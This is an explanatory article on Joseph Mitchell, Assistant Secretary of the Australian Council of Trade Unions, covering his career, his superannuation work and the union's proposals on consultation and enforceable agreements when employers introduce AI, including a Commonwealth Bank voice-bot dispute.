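# Joseph Mitchell, Assistant Secretary of the Australian Council of Trade Unions: career and work on AI

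## Who is Joseph Mitchell, and how did he become Assistant Secretary?

Joseph Mitchell is one of two Assistant Secretaries of the Australian Council of Trade Unions (ACTU), the national body to which most Australian unions belong. He joined its staff in 2016, worked for several years on retirement savings, and became an elected officer in mid-2023. He now often speaks for the ACTU on artificial intelligence at work.

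### The ACTU and the system around it

Workers join unions, which affiliate to the Australian Council of Trade Unions (ACTU). According to Australian Unions' public guide, *About the Australian Council of Trade Unions*, the ACTU dates from 1927 and has over 30 affiliated unions with almost two million members. The totals change from year to year; the ACTU counted 43 affiliates in 2018 and nearly 1.8 million members in 2024. The ACTU says its job is to co-ordinate union campaigns, represent workers in government and other forums in Australia and overseas, and give its affiliates industrial and policy support.

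Four elected officers lead the ACTU: a President, a Secretary and two Assistant Secretaries. A Congress of union delegates elects them every three years. If an office falls vacant between Congresses, the Executive fills it. The Executive is a smaller elected body of representatives from the affiliated unions and the state and territory labour councils. Whoever it chooses needs the next Congress's support to stay on.

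Much of Mitchell's work involves a few institutions of Australian employment law. The Fair Work Commission is the national tribunal that sets minimum wages and deals with workplace disputes. It also sets the conditions in awards, which are legally binding minimum terms for an industry or occupation. According to a summary in the ACTU's *Media Releases*, 2.67 million workers were due a rise from July 2023 under one of its decisions on minimum and award wages. An enterprise agreement is narrower than an award. It is a legally binding deal on pay and conditions between an employer and its workforce.

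Superannuation is Australia's compulsory retirement saving system. Employers pay into an investment fund, and workers draw on the money when they retire. Unions have an unusually large stake in it because, according to the ACTU's *Superannuation (Objective) Bill 2023 [Provisions]* (2024), they first won it for many workers through industrial action, bargaining and cases before the national arbitration tribunal and the High Court. Paul Keating's Labor government later made it universal through a law called the Superannuation Guarantee. The ACTU treats the contributions as deferred wages, which partly explains why a union body employs people to work on investment funds.

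### From policy officer to workers' capital

Mitchell studied economics and arts at the Australian National University, where he earned a bachelor's degree in each, and the University of New South Wales awarded him a graduate certificate in applied finance. According to the ACTU's official profile, *Joseph Mitchell*, he joined the organisation in 2016 and, before his election, served as Policy Officer and Political Director, worked with the Innovation and Growth Taskforces and, most recently, headed the ACTU Centre for Workers' Capital. "Workers' capital" is the unions' name for workers' retirement savings and for union work on how funds govern and invest them.

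The profile doesn't date any of these posts, and other sources firmly date only one of his staff jobs. An ACTU submission from July 2018 lists him as Workers' Capital Organising Officer. He presumably became head of the Centre between then and the middle of 2023. According to a 2024 speaker biography published by the Regional Australia Institute, he oversaw the ACTU's national and international engagement on superannuation and retirement outcomes in that senior job. The biography also lists experience in responsible investment, compliance and governance, in an industry then worth $3.5 trillion.

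Mitchell seems to have come up through the ACTU's own staff, as a policy and finance specialist. Neither of his two biographies includes a post at an affiliated union. By contrast, Scott Connolly, who was an Assistant Secretary until 2023, came to the ACTU after 16 years at the Transport Workers Union. Liam O'Brien, who holds the other Assistant Secretary post, started as an organiser at the Australian Workers' Union in 2003 and rose to national vice-president.

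### The 2018 superannuation submission

The ACTU's *Superannuation is an industrial right* (July 2018) shows what the specialism was about. It was a response to the Productivity Commission, the federal government's economic advisory body, which was reviewing the superannuation system. The document lists Mitchell as the contact for questions, but this doesn't show that he wrote it, and the positions in it are the ACTU's.

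The dispute was over default funds, which receive workers' contributions when they have not picked a fund themselves. A place on the default list is therefore very valuable to a fund. Awards named the default funds, and by law the Fair Work Commission decided which funds qualified. In a draft report, the Productivity Commission recommended giving the choice to a panel appointed by a minister, while the ACTU wanted to keep it in the industrial system.

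The ACTU began its case with the Manufacturing Grocers decision, in which the High Court had held that a claim for employer contributions to superannuation was an "industrial matter", something an award could cover. The ACTU inferred that workers have a right to bargain collectively over which fund receives their money. This inference goes further beyond the ruling than the submission suggests. In the passage the ACTU quoted, the judges stressed that the claims before them were limited to payments into schemes of an approved form, and said the objection failed because of that limit. The ruling supports having superannuation in awards, but it does not settle which public body should draw up the list of default funds.

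The ACTU also cited the Productivity Commission's own findings that default funds did better on average than funds people chose for themselves, and that not-for-profit industry funds, which unions and employers set up for particular industries, performed best. It credited these results to the Fair Work Commission's process, in which workers have a voice, but offered no comparison to show that the process was the cause. The ACTU itself complained that the selection procedure then in the law had never had a chance to operate. The good returns must therefore have come from funds selected under earlier arrangements, which makes the ACTU's claim harder to sustain.

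That complaint was probably the ACTU's best argument, though. The Productivity Commission had recommended the procedure in 2012 and advised letting it run for ten years before any review. Now it proposed a shortlist that, in the ACTU's view, was much like the existing one except for who would compile it. The ACTU attributed this to politics, calling the inquiry a tool for moving bank-owned, for-profit funds into the default market.

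The Productivity Commission had also argued that the changing nature of work made the Fair Work Commission less relevant. The ACTU replied that changing who picks the funds would do nothing for contractors or gig workers who received no compulsory contributions. It asked for contributions for all workers, however they were engaged, and for an end to age limits and the rule that excluded people earning under $450 a month. It also wanted for-profit funds barred from default status.

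Another request was to write the contribution requirement into the National Employment Standards, the statutory minimum entitlements, so that it would cover workers with neither an award nor an enterprise agreement. In March 2023 two Labor ministers, Burke and Jones, announced legislation to add a right to superannuation to the Standards (*Government enshrines workers’ right to superannuation*). The ACTU had been asking for this since at least July 2018, but the announcement does not show what Mitchell personally contributed.

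### Succeeding Scott Connolly

Connolly, still Assistant Secretary, also spoke about superannuation in the ACTU's *New payday rule to help stamp out failure to pay super* (2 May 2023), supporting a plan to make employers pay it at the same time as wages. The ACTU estimated that employers were failing to pay up to $5 billion a year in superannuation.

He left within a fortnight. Tony Burke, as workplace relations minister, named Connolly in *Appointments to the Fair Work Commission* as one of eight new members of the tribunal, starting on 15 May 2023. Burke presented the appointments as a correction, saying that 26 of the 27 permanent members the previous conservative government had appointed came from employer backgrounds.

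Mitchell first appears as Assistant Secretary about two months later, on 20 July, when the ACTU (2023) quoted him in a short release on unemployment figures. The same month, the Centre for Future Work's *Australian and global union leader Sharan Burrow to deliver second annual Carmichael Lecture* (2023), a notice for a public lecture, described him as the "newly elected ACTU Assistant Secretary" who would put the audience's questions to the speaker.

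It is fairly safe to infer that Mitchell succeeded Connolly, although no ACTU announcement of his election has surfaced. There are only two Assistant Secretaries, and O'Brien has held one of the posts since the end of 2018, so the vacancy in 2023 must have been Connolly's.

Mitchell also appears to have taken Connolly's place on the board of TelstraSuper, a retirement fund with its origins at the telecommunications company Telstra. The ACTU nominates all four directors who represent the fund's members. TelstraSuper's *Governance & Disclosure* dates Connolly's resignation to 12 May 2023, which left eight directors for nine seats. Mitchell was the next to join, on 24 July. The ACTU could have nominated anyone, so the seat alone would prove little about who became Assistant Secretary, but together with the count of Assistant Secretaries it suggests that Mitchell took over Connolly's responsibilities.

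The Executive very likely elected Mitchell, though this is also an inference. Congress meets every three years and met in 2024, so there was no ordinary Congress in 2023. The Executive had filled the two previous vacancies. The ACTU (2015) announced on 24 March that the Executive had unanimously elected Connolly, and the ACTU (2018) reported on 10 December that a special Executive meeting had done the same for O'Brien.

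The dated evidence shows only that Mitchell was elected between the middle of May and 20 July 2023. The vote may have taken place in late May or June, because the ACTU put out a statement for each of the earlier elections, but its list of releases from 30 June to 26 July has none for Mitchell.

### Re-election, and new leaders above him

Mitchell first went before a full Congress the following year, in Adelaide. The ACTU (2024) announced on 5 June that Congress had re-elected all four officers: Michele O'Neil as President, Sally McManus as Secretary, and O'Brien and Mitchell as Assistant Secretaries. More than 1,000 delegates attended. All four officers were unopposed, which shows that the affiliated unions were content to keep the team but gives little indication of how Mitchell would have fared in a contest. In a joint statement, the officers named "unprecedented technological change" alongside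 the cost of living as a pressure on working people.

The ACTU's *Elected Officers* still listed the same four under their existing titles in May 2026. On 28 July, the ACTU (2026) announced that McManus would step down at the end of August and O'Neil later in the year. They had taken office in 2017 and 2018 respectively, and were the longest-serving leadership pair since 1969. The ACTU presented the move as renewal after a run of new workplace rights and a return to membership growth, but SBS News' *ACTU leaders Sally McManus and Michele O'Neil to step aside*, a news agency report, placed it amid "ongoing turbulence in the movement".

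The Executive, which fills any vacancy between Congresses, chose the new Secretary. The ACTU (2026) reported on 11 August that it had appointed Melissa Donnelly from 31 August. She had led the Community and Public Sector Union for seven years. The ACTU was also to have a new President before the end of the year.

Mitchell stayed on as Assistant Secretary after the handover, though neither ACTU statement about it mentions the Assistant Secretaries. On 10 November 2026 he spoke in that role in the ACTU's *Unions strongly welcome PM’s AI safety regulator and regulation*, a response to the government's plan for mandatory AI protections. He has therefore been an ACTU officer for about three years longer than the current Secretary. The next Congress, in the ACTU's centenary year of 2027, will vote on the leadership team.

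## What does his job cover, and how did AI become a large part of it?

The ACTU does not appear to have published a list of Mitchell's responsibilities. Its official profile of the other Assistant Secretary, *Liam O'Brien*, lists his as work health and safety, workers' compensation, and skills and vocational training, but Mitchell's profile names no subjects. Mitchell seems to have kept responsibility for superannuation when he became an officer and added AI from about May 2024, judging by the boards he has joined, the hearings he has attended and the topics on which the ACTU quotes him.

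### Superannuation

Mitchell was the only one of TelstraSuper's four member representatives to come from the ACTU itself. According to TelstraSuper's *Board members*, the other three worked for the Communications, Electrical and Plumbing Union or the Community and Public Sector Union.

He almost certainly no longer holds the seat, because the fund has merged into the larger Aware Super. Financial Newswire's *TelstraSuper, Aware Super finalise $235b merger* dates the transfer to 30 April 2026. Before the merger, Aware Super said that the ACTU and Telstra would each nominate one new director to its board. The ACTU may have nominated Mitchell, but no announcement of its choice has surfaced.

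A place on a superannuation board is not unusual for a union leader, so by itself it is little evidence of what Mitchell's job covers. Donnelly, the new Secretary, has been a director of CSC, which runs superannuation for federal public servants, since July 2020. She is the nominee of the ACTU's President, according to CSC's *Ms Melissa Donnelly*. Mitchell's public work on superannuation is better evidence of what his job covers.

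On 1 March 2024 he was a witness at a Senate hearing on a bill to write the purpose of superannuation into law. A law that reserves the money for retirement makes it harder to argue for early withdrawals, for example to buy a home. Parliament of Australia's *Public hearing* lists him with Casey Thompson, the ACTU's Workers' Capital Manager, so he probably still oversees the area he used to run, or at least speaks for it.

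The following February he argued for keeping worker representatives on fund boards. A Senate inquiry led by Andrew Bragg, of the conservative Liberal Party, had recommended abolishing equal representation, under which workers' and employers' representatives nominate equal numbers of directors. In the ACTU's *Abolishing representative boards would cost workers in retirement* (2025), Mitchell called this a direct threat to the financial security of millions of people.

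The case relied on figures from the Super Members Council, which lobbies for profit-to-member funds. By its count, these funds had beaten non-representative ones by an average of 1.6 per cent a year for 20 years, which it valued at an extra $190,000 for the average Australian. A gap of that size would make a lump sum roughly a third larger after 20 years. But the two groups of funds differ in more than their boards. Profit-to-member funds have no shareholders to pay, which could explain part of the gap. Mitchell said the evidence was clear that funds with worker representatives on their boards generate higher returns, but the figures cannot establish that. The ACTU had made much the same inference in its 2018 submission. Mitchell also held a board seat under the system he was defending, which the ACTU's statement did not mention.

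### How the AI work grew

By then, a parliamentary inquiry had also drawn Mitchell into work on AI. The Senate set up a Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence in March 2024, and the ACTU and three of its affiliates were due to appear before it on 21 May. In his earliest known statement on AI, which the ACTU (2024) released that day, Mitchell warned of "unblinking surveillance", hiring and firing by algorithm, theft of creative work, and discrimination. He also wanted workers to share in any productivity gains.

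It is unclear whether Mitchell himself testified. Johnson's (2024) news report on the hearing, *Jobs and elections already affected by AI, Senate committee hears*, quotes him, but the quotations match the press statement almost word for word.

He did appear before the next inquiry, in which a House of Representatives committee on employment, education and training examined the "digital transformation of workplaces", meaning mainly AI and automated decision-making. The committee heard the ACTU in Canberra on 9 August 2024. Parliament of Australia's *Public hearings* lists four people who came with Mitchell: Liam Byrne, who co-ordinated the ACTU's work on future work and unionism; Jack Boutros of the Transport Workers' Union; and the gig workers Utsav Bhattarai and Benjamin Fairless.

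Bhattarai gave the committee a first-hand account of algorithmic management, the use of software to allocate, monitor or assess work. He had reported a safety problem through the app and got an automated reply that he called irrelevant. He said it was like "shouting into a void". The Parliament of Australia's *Data, privacy and surveillance*, a chapter of the committee's report, reproduces this evidence.

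In another chapter, Parliament of Australia's *Opportunities*, the committee summarised Mitchell's argument that employers should share productivity gains equitably with workers through higher wages and better conditions. It named enterprise bargaining and legislation as possible ways to do this, and noted that several witnesses wanted the same thing. However, none of the chapter's four recommendations would require employers to share these gains. They cover research and collaboration, training, help for small businesses, and the design of compliance software.

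By November Mitchell was giving reporters more specific examples. *Artificial Intelligence Could Lead to Workplace Surveillance and Discrimination* (Boscaini, 2024), an ABC News story, quoted him on hospitals and clinics, where he thought AI could improve the reading of scans and take over much of the paperwork. He worried about how employers would use the time saved. He argued that writing up notes also gives health workers a chance to reflect, and that an employer who fills those hours with more patients risks burning them out. This point is more interesting than the usual warning about job losses because it would apply even where the technology works well and nobody is dismissed.

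He also raised concerns with Boscaini about monitoring of where workers are, how often they go to the toilet and whom they talk to, and about rostering software that assigns shifts based on factors workers can't see.

Mitchell's case was weaker in another story from late 2024. Taylor's *Unions call for worker-centric AI laws* reported that one in three Australians were at risk of losing their jobs to AI by 2030, and linked this to research by the Social Policy Group. Mitchell said every worker and small business would be alarmed. He then used the research to support policies the unions already favoured, including vocational training and new jobs in clean energy.

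Being at risk is a much looser idea than being expected to lose a job, and the early employment data were less alarming. In *AFR Workforce Summit, Sydney*, a 2026 speech she gave as workplace relations minister, Rishworth said the mix of jobs was not changing faster than usual and young graduates were still finding work. She also reported slightly slower growth in the most exposed occupations, such as filing clerks. These figures can't show what will happen by 2030, and she said they were not predictive.

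The House committee tabled its full report on 11 February 2025, and Mitchell responded the next day in the ACTU's *New report on AI recommends stronger rights and protections for workers* (2025). He welcomed the committee's proposals on surveillance, consultation and workers' data as the Albanese government's "forward-thinking approach", although the government had not yet adopted them. A federal election was close, and much of his statement attacked the opposition leader, Peter Dutton. He attacked Dutton again two days later, in a defence of superannuation boards.

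After the election, the ACTU moved from commenting on other people's inquiries to holding its own events. In 2025, Mitchell spoke for its plan to make employers consult workers and reach AI Implementation Agreements before introducing AI. On 3 September, the ACTU held a symposium at Parliament House with the Centre for Future Work and a University of Melbourne research centre on employment law. According to the ACTU's *Unions seizing the opportunities of AI and protecting the fair go* (2025), participants included ride-share drivers, actors, nurses, retail and bank workers, and software developers. AAP's *Unions embrace AI push but call for tech protections* reported one worker's complaint that the new role her employer offered was different from her old one and might not last.

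Three members of the government spoke: Tim Ayres, Andrew Charlton and Andrew Leigh. Leigh's address (Treasury, 2025) included the same hopeful example Mitchell had given the ABC, of AI helping health workers read scans. In *Speech at the ACTU Symposium*, Ayres wanted "fast adoption" with unions closely involved, and said regulation would need to be precise. He did not promise the new laws the ACTU was asking for.

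In the ACTU's statement on the event, Mitchell said workers there had shown that AI could bring benefits where they had a fair say and proper training, and had described good employers who already consulted their staff. He objected to what he called an American "let it rip" approach. His tone had changed since May 2024, when he called AI a problem to tackle head-on, but his position had changed less, since he had also asked for a share of the gains then.

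In April 2026 he spoke again after a Sydney summit of unions and Microsoft, warning that employers who left workers out of system design risked failed projects (Maher, 2026, *ACTU warns of AI failures if workers ignored*). The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, also listed him as a speaker for its 2026 conference on AI and work. The entry repeats his ACTU biography and lists no session, so it shows little more than that he was invited.

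### His seats on government bodies

Mitchell has also joined three bodies through which the federal government consults unions and employers. The dates come from *Mr. Joseph Mitchell*, his entry in the Australian Government's directory.

| Body | Mitchell's term | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Labour Platform Consultative Committee | 7 March 2025 to 6 March 2027 | Work through digital platforms |
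| National Workplace Relations Consultative Council | 16 September 2025 to 15 September 2027 | Workplace relations in general |
| AI Employment and Workplaces Forum | From 29 April 2026 | AI's effects on jobs and workplaces |

The Council is a standing forum where government, employers and unions discuss workplace policy. In a speech on the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations website, the minister cited it as an example of the "constructive dialogue" she wanted more of. The Committee's duties are harder to establish. Its name suggests consultation on the apps that assign ride-share and delivery work, which would fit with Mitchell's work in 2024, when he took gig workers to Parliament.

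Only the Forum concerns AI directly. The Australian Government's *AI Employment and Workplaces Forum* describes its purpose as carrying out the aims of the National AI Plan, the government's overall AI strategy, in the labour market. This includes finding productivity benefits, managing risks and helping workers adapt as their jobs change. Every member's term, including Mitchell's, formally runs to 31 December 2099, presumably because nobody has set an actual end date.

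Amanda Rishworth chairs it. The union members are Mitchell, McManus, Gerard Dwyer of the shop workers' union and Nicole McPherson of the Finance Sector Union. The employer members are Bran Black, Innes Willox and Andrew McKellar, who lead the country's three main business groups. The other members are Skye Cappuccio, Megan Lilly, Patrick Kidd of the Future Skills Organisation, and Marie Boland, who was chief executive of Safe Work Australia when she gave evidence to the House inquiry. The directory lists McManus, who stepped down as Secretary in August, but not Donnelly.

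Many of these people had already argued about AI in public. Black, McPherson, Boland, Kidd and Mitchell were all witnesses at the House inquiry in 2024. Black and Mitchell also disagreed in Boscaini's story, where Black said existing law was enough.

It is unclear how much influence the seat gives Mitchell. The Australian Government classes the Forum as a non-statutory advisory body, and HCAMag's *Government moves to rein in workplace AI* reported that it would meet at least three times a year. Rishworth said its discussions would cover trust, capability, transparency, safety and productivity, and that this kind of co-operation did not involve "a right of veto". But its members do get to comment early on possible changes to the law. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *FOI documents for release* show that officials planned to consult unions and employers on their review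 of workplace law before publishing it.

### How the ACTU's officers share the subject

Mitchell is the ACTU's most regular spokesman on AI, but every other officer who served during his first three years also spoke on it or represented the ACTU in a debate about it. O'Brien represented the ACTU at the Australian Institute of Employment Rights' *Ron McCallum Debate 2024 Halloween Special* (2024), on AI at work. When the Senate committee reported a month later, McManus responded in the ACTU's *Unions welcome plans to protect workers from AI misuse* (2024). Michele O'Neil, as President, discussed AI in ABC Radio National's *ACTU Calls for AI Regulation to Enhance Productivity and Protect Workers* (2025), an interview before the government's economic roundtable that August. Ayres later credited "Sally, Michele, Joseph and colleagues" with the unions' part in the roundtable, but did not say what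 each had done.

Some overlap with O'Brien's work is hard to avoid. The Senate committee wanted to use health and safety law to control the risks of AI, and O'Brien covers both health and safety and retraining. Mitchell may have taken on the rest of the AI work because O'Brien already had two large portfolios, or because Mitchell had worked with the ACTU's Innovation Taskforce as a staff member, but the ACTU does not seem to have explained why.

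The President and Secretary may have stepped in when AI became part of a larger political argument, while Mitchell did the steadier work of hearings, events and committees. This explanation fits 2024 and 2025 fairly well, but is less consistent with November 2026, when Mitchell spoke for the ACTU on the Prime Minister's plan for an AI safety regulator, a bigger announcement than either committee's report.

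Donnelly's arrival could change the arrangement again. Her former union sent three witnesses of its own to the House inquiry, and while she led it, she warned the government not to repeat the mistakes of robodebt with AI. Robodebt was an automated scheme that wrongly pursued welfare recipients for debts.

It is less clear who makes the ACTU's AI policy. The ACTU names the officer who speaks in its press statements, but staff such as Byrne may have drafted the position, and affiliated unions supply much of the evidence from their own workplaces.

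## What does he ask of employers and the law when AI comes into a workplace?

Mitchell wants employers to involve workers before they bring in AI, and he wants the law to require it. Employers now generally have to consult only after they have decided on a major change, and they can go ahead even if the whole workforce objects. In July 2025 the ACTU proposed that employers should have to reach an enforceable agreement with their workers before they bring in AI.

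### His case for involving workers

Mitchell made his argument most fully in the ACTU's statement *Unions seek enforceable agreements on the use of AI* (29 July 2025). He accepted that AI could raise productivity, but said this depended on well-trained and well-supported workers helping to introduce it. They know the work, and they can hinder the technology's adoption if they distrust it. He said workers would be "all in" if they knew they would not lose their jobs to AI.

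According to Mitchell, research shows that the productivity gains come when workers are protected and take part in the process. He did not name the research, but DEWR, the federal employment department, cites case studies from OECD countries in which worker consultation was often credited with the success of AI projects. This is fairly weak evidence, because well-run firms may be better at both consulting staff and installing software. A comparison of similar workplaces with and without consultation would be stronger evidence.

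He also appealed to employers who already consult workers, saying that agreements would protect them by holding other companies to the same standard. That makes sense if consultation takes time and money, but it is in some tension with his claim about productivity. If consulting workers reliably benefited companies, employers who did it would need little protection from rivals that didn't.

Mitchell has asked since 2024 for workers to share in the gains from AI. The ACTU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the policy its Congress endorsed that year, commits unions to bargaining for "AI productivity clauses" that tie pay to the value workers produce. In July 2025 the ACTU listed the guarantees it wanted in its proposed agreements, but pay was not among them, so workers would apparently have to win their share through ordinary wage bargaining.

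### The existing duty to consult

The Fair Work Act, the main federal employment law, imposes no general duty to consult workers about new technology. But it requires every enterprise agreement to include a consultation term, and awards have their own standard consultation clause.

Under the award clause, which the nurses' union reproduced in a filing (ANMF, 2024), the duty begins when an employer makes a "definite decision" on a major change, for example to technology or structure, that will probably affect employees significantly. Buying an AI tool therefore does not by itself trigger the duty.

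The Fair Work Commission's *Model terms for enterprise agreements and copied State instruments* (2025) lists significant effects, including dismissals, reduced job security, fewer promotion opportunities, different hours, and a need to retrain or transfer staff. The duty would probably cover a program that takes over a large part of someone's job, but not one that tidies up emails.

This model term automatically becomes part of a new enterprise agreement that lacks a valid consultation term. Employers and workers can negotiate different wording. Where the model term applies, the employer must:

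- notify the affected workers and their representatives of the decision
- discuss the change, its likely effects and ways to avoid or reduce any harm, as soon as practicable
- explain in writing what the change is, the reasons for it and its expected effects
- give prompt and genuine consideration to what workers raise, and take reasonable steps to tell them the outcome.

The employer can withhold confidential or commercially sensitive information. The duty to give reasons was new in 2025, and some organisations opposed it. The Fair Work Commission (2025) explained that workers who understood the purpose of a change might be able to suggest a less harmful way to achieve it.

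Employers do not need their workers' consent and keep the right to make the final decision. The Fair Work Ombudsman, the federal agency that advises employers and workers on workplace law, states this explicitly in its guide *Consultation and cooperation in the workplace*.

If an employer fails to consult, workers or their union can use the dispute procedure in the award or enterprise agreement. Every enterprise agreement must have a procedure through which the Fair Work Commission or another independent person can settle disputes. Unions can also go to court. In 2010 the Federal Court considered a union's claim that the rail company QR Limited had broken the consultation clause in its agreement.

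An employer that breaches these clauses can also face an indirect penalty. The law firm Workplace Law advises that compliance is especially important in redundancies. An employer can normally defeat an unfair dismissal claim by showing that the redundancy was genuine, but it can lose that defence if it did not consult as the award or agreement required. The worker would still have to show that the dismissal was unfair.

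### Before or after the decision

An employer must consult staff when it proposes a change to regular rosters or working hours, but for other major changes, including the introduction of AI, it can wait until it has made a definite decision. It could therefore spend months testing a system, sign the contract and decide which jobs to cut before talking to staff.

In the QR case, Justice Logan regarded asking people "I'm thinking of doing this; what have you got to say about that?" as consultation, but not telling them "this is what is going to be done."

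The ACTU used this reasoning in its *Model Terms for Enterprise Agreements & Copied State Instruments* (2024), a submission to the Fair Work Commission. It asked the Commission to drop "definite decision" from the model term and make employers consult on proposals. It also wanted to stop employers from introducing a change before consulting. The ACTU acknowledged that its wording would depart from the awards and from the 1984 test cases behind them.

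The Fair Work Commission thought there was "much to be said" for the view that genuine consultation must generally come before a decision. But it kept the existing rule, under which the basic duty to consult begins with a decision, partly because the law required new model terms by 26 February 2025 and partly because the Commission wanted evidence about the consequences of a change. It planned to return to the question later that year. In February 2026 the ACTU was still describing the duty this way, so the rule had probably not changed by then.

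Even the ACTU's wording would have left employers with the final say, because the case law the ACTU cited is clear that a right to be consulted is not a veto or joint decision-making. But for AI, the ACTU's Congress wanted a "right to not just be consulted but to participate in decision making".

### The notice of February 2026

On 27 February 2026 the ACTU announced that it had written to the main employer bodies to remind them of their duty to consult. In *AI* (2026), it promised a coordinated response to employers who ignored the duty.

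Mitchell said in the announcement that "Australia is not America" and that employers had to consult "as soon as a decision is made to introduce AI and before its implementation". He said those who did not risked dispute proceedings and damage to their reputations.

Mitchell was right about the timing but overstated what employers must do. He said workers' rights required employers to work out with staff how to avoid job losses and retrain people. The standard clauses only require employers to discuss ways to avoid or reduce harm, so an employer can do this in good faith and still cut the jobs.

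The ACTU also said that the basic obligations "apply to all employers". This is too broad, because the obligations come from awards and enterprise agreements, and an employer does not generally owe them to a worker who has neither. Most employers probably do have these obligations to at least one employee, but only when a change is major and likely to have significant effects.

According to the Fair Work Ombudsman, an employer that decides to dismiss 15 or more employees for economic, technological, structural or similar reasons must notify or consult a union if it knew, or should have known, that at least one of them was a member. This applies even if none of them is covered by an award or enterprise agreement. An employer that replaced ten workers without an award or agreement with AI would have neither duty, although state and territory health and safety laws might still require some consultation.

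Contractors are mostly outside the system as well. Some gig workers may have consultation rights under newer minimum standards orders or collective agreements, depending on the terms. In its Congress policy, the ACTU asks for regulation that gives contractors the same rights as employees.

### AI Implementation Agreements

The ACTU's July 2025 proposal would change both the timing of consultation and its result. Before introducing new AI technology, an employer would have to consult its staff and reach an AI Implementation Agreement with them. According to the ACTU, the agreement would include guarantees on:

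- job security
- skills development and retraining
- transparency about how the employer uses the technology
- privacy, and the collection and use of data.

A national Artificial Intelligence Act and a National AI Authority would support the agreements. The ACTU seems to have expanded its plans for the Authority over time. In the 2024 Congress policy, the Authority's main job was to coordinate the government's work on AI. The July 2025 statement called for a regulator with the resources to support the new laws. By November 2026, Donnelly was asking for a workplace AI regulator with enforcement powers (Sugue, 2026, *Unions urge AI workplace protections in Senate inquiry*). The government promised AI legislation and a regulator a few days later.

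Mitchell also said a company without an agreement should not be eligible for government contracts or funding such as research and development incentives. This could matter a great deal to a technology company or a large government supplier, but much less to a café or a small shop.

The ACTU's statement left out what happens if an employer and its workers cannot agree. Workers would have a veto if the employer then had to abandon the technology, but only a strong bargaining position if the Fair Work Commission could impose terms. The Congress policy suggests arbitration, because it calls for the commission's power to decide disputes about AI to be "clear and unequivocal". Mitchell's funding penalty suggests that employers could still use AI without an agreement, since the penalty would otherwise be largely unnecessary.

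The ACTU also did not define "new AI technologies", exempt small employers, or explain who would negotiate in a workplace without a union. These details would largely determine the scheme's cost.

The transparency guarantee responds to a complaint that Donnelly made to the Senate inquiry. National Australia Bank had just announced 2,500 job cuts, and she said its managers refused to tell the union whether AI was involved. The bank's chief executive later denied in the media that the cuts were connected to AI. The model term already requires employers to give reasons for a major change, but it lets them withhold commercially sensitive information. A specific duty to disclose the use of AI would settle such questions earlier.

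### The right to refuse AI

Marin-Guzman (2025) reported in *ACTU Advocates for Workers' Right to Refuse AI Use* that unions wanted workers to be able to refuse to use AI if it was not in the public interest. The ACTU's Congress policy includes this demand, but it is narrower than a general right to refuse.

The policy would give workers in "some fields" the right to reject AI completely, in the public interest, where its use would be inappropriate or carry undue risk. It gives the example of medical decision-making, so a group of doctors might refuse to let software choose treatments. An accountant could not refuse a spreadsheet tool just because she disliked it.

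Another, more open-ended passage calls for an end to any barriers that stop workers deciding how they will work with technology, and adds that workers might decide not to adopt AI for "certain applications". The policy includes no independent test of the public interest, so workers could end up judging it for themselves, and an employer would have good reason to worry about that.

Mitchell did not repeat the demand in his July 2025 statement. The ACTU may have dropped it from the campaign for the time being, or expected the new agreements to deal with such cases.

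### An example: the Commonwealth Bank's voice bot

A 2025 dispute at the Commonwealth Bank shows what difference the proposal could make. In July the bank said it would cut 45 customer service jobs because a new AI "voice bot" had reduced calls. Staff told their union that calls were rising. According to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*, the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones.

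The union said the bank would not be open about its call volumes, and took it to the Fair Work Commission. In August the bank reversed the cuts. The union reported that the bank would apologise to the 45 workers and still offer a payment to any who wanted to leave. In Information Age's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts, admits error*, the bank confirmed it had been wrong to decide it no longer needed the jobs.

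The table compares the bank's obligations under the current model term with those under the ACTU's proposal. The bank's own agreement may have used different wording.

| | Current model term | ACTU proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Start of talks | After a definite decision on a change likely to cost jobs | Before the bank introduces the bot |
| Information | The change, the reasons and the expected effects, except for confidential material | How the bank will use the bot, with protections for workers' data |
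| The 45 jobs | A discussion of ways to avoid or reduce the harm | A guarantee on job security, of unknown strength |
| Retraining | A possible topic for the discussion | A guarantee |
| Workers' agreement | Not necessary | Necessary |
| If talks fail | The bank can go ahead, but the union can bring a dispute if the bank did not consult properly | Unclear, but the bank could lose government contracts and incentives |

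The bank would also have to notify or consult the union if it went on to dismiss 15 or more of the workers.

The workers kept their jobs under the existing system, as employers could fairly point out, but they spent about a month after the announcement expecting to lose them, and their union had to go to a tribunal. Earlier consultation would probably have exposed the mistake, because the people answering the phones knew that calls were increasing. Mitchell wants employers to use this kind of knowledge.

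It is less useful as evidence about job guarantees. If the bot really had reduced calls, earlier talks might not have saved anyone's job. That would have depended on whether "job security" meant a ban on redundancies or only help finding another role.

The bank's next round of bargaining shows that a strong guarantee may be hard to win. The Finance Sector Union's *Commonwealth Bank Enterprise Agreement 2026* (2026) lists the union's demands, which included no forced redundancies because of AI and consultation before any definite decision. Its summary of the proposed deal mentions an AI committee and a new provision on workforce change, training and reskilling, but neither of those demands. The summary is incomplete, so the full agreement may have included more. Staff were due to vote on the agreement between 12 and 17 November 2026.

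### What employers object to

Employers made their most detailed objections in the Fair Work Commission's review of its model terms in 2024 and 2025. They were objecting to earlier consultation about any major change, not to the ACTU's AI agreements, but their objections would probably apply more strongly to the agreements, which require more of employers.

The Australian Retailers Association, or ARA, wanted to keep the existing terms and "broadly opposes any amendments". The Fair Work Commission recorded that employer and industry groups were universally concerned about consulting on proposals. They argued that:

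- employers would not know when the duty began
- early consultation would get in the way of developing business plans
- it could conflict with public companies' disclosure obligations
- there was too little evidence for abandoning a rule that had lasted for decades.

Uncertainty about timing seems the most serious of these for AI. Companies often try out AI tools in one team at a time, and suppliers add AI features to software that a business already uses, so it may be hard to tell when an employer "proposes" to introduce AI. If each new tool needed its own agreement, the delay and paperwork could easily outweigh the benefit of a minor tool.

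The ACTU's submission predates these objections but partly answers some of them. It suggested that the existing test also causes arguments, over whether an employer has made a "definite" decision. It pointed out that employers already have to consult on proposed roster changes, and that the Ombudsman's best-practice advice goes well beyond what the ACTU was asking for. In its 2026 notice, the ACTU added that many enterprise agreements already require consultation before a decision. These points suggest that earlier consultation is workable. They support compulsory AI agreements less strongly, because an employer that consults early still makes the final decision.

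The ACTU's draft also kept the exemption for confidential and commercially sensitive information. This partly addresses the concern about disclosure, but a company planning a sensitive restructure could withhold the facts workers would need to influence it.

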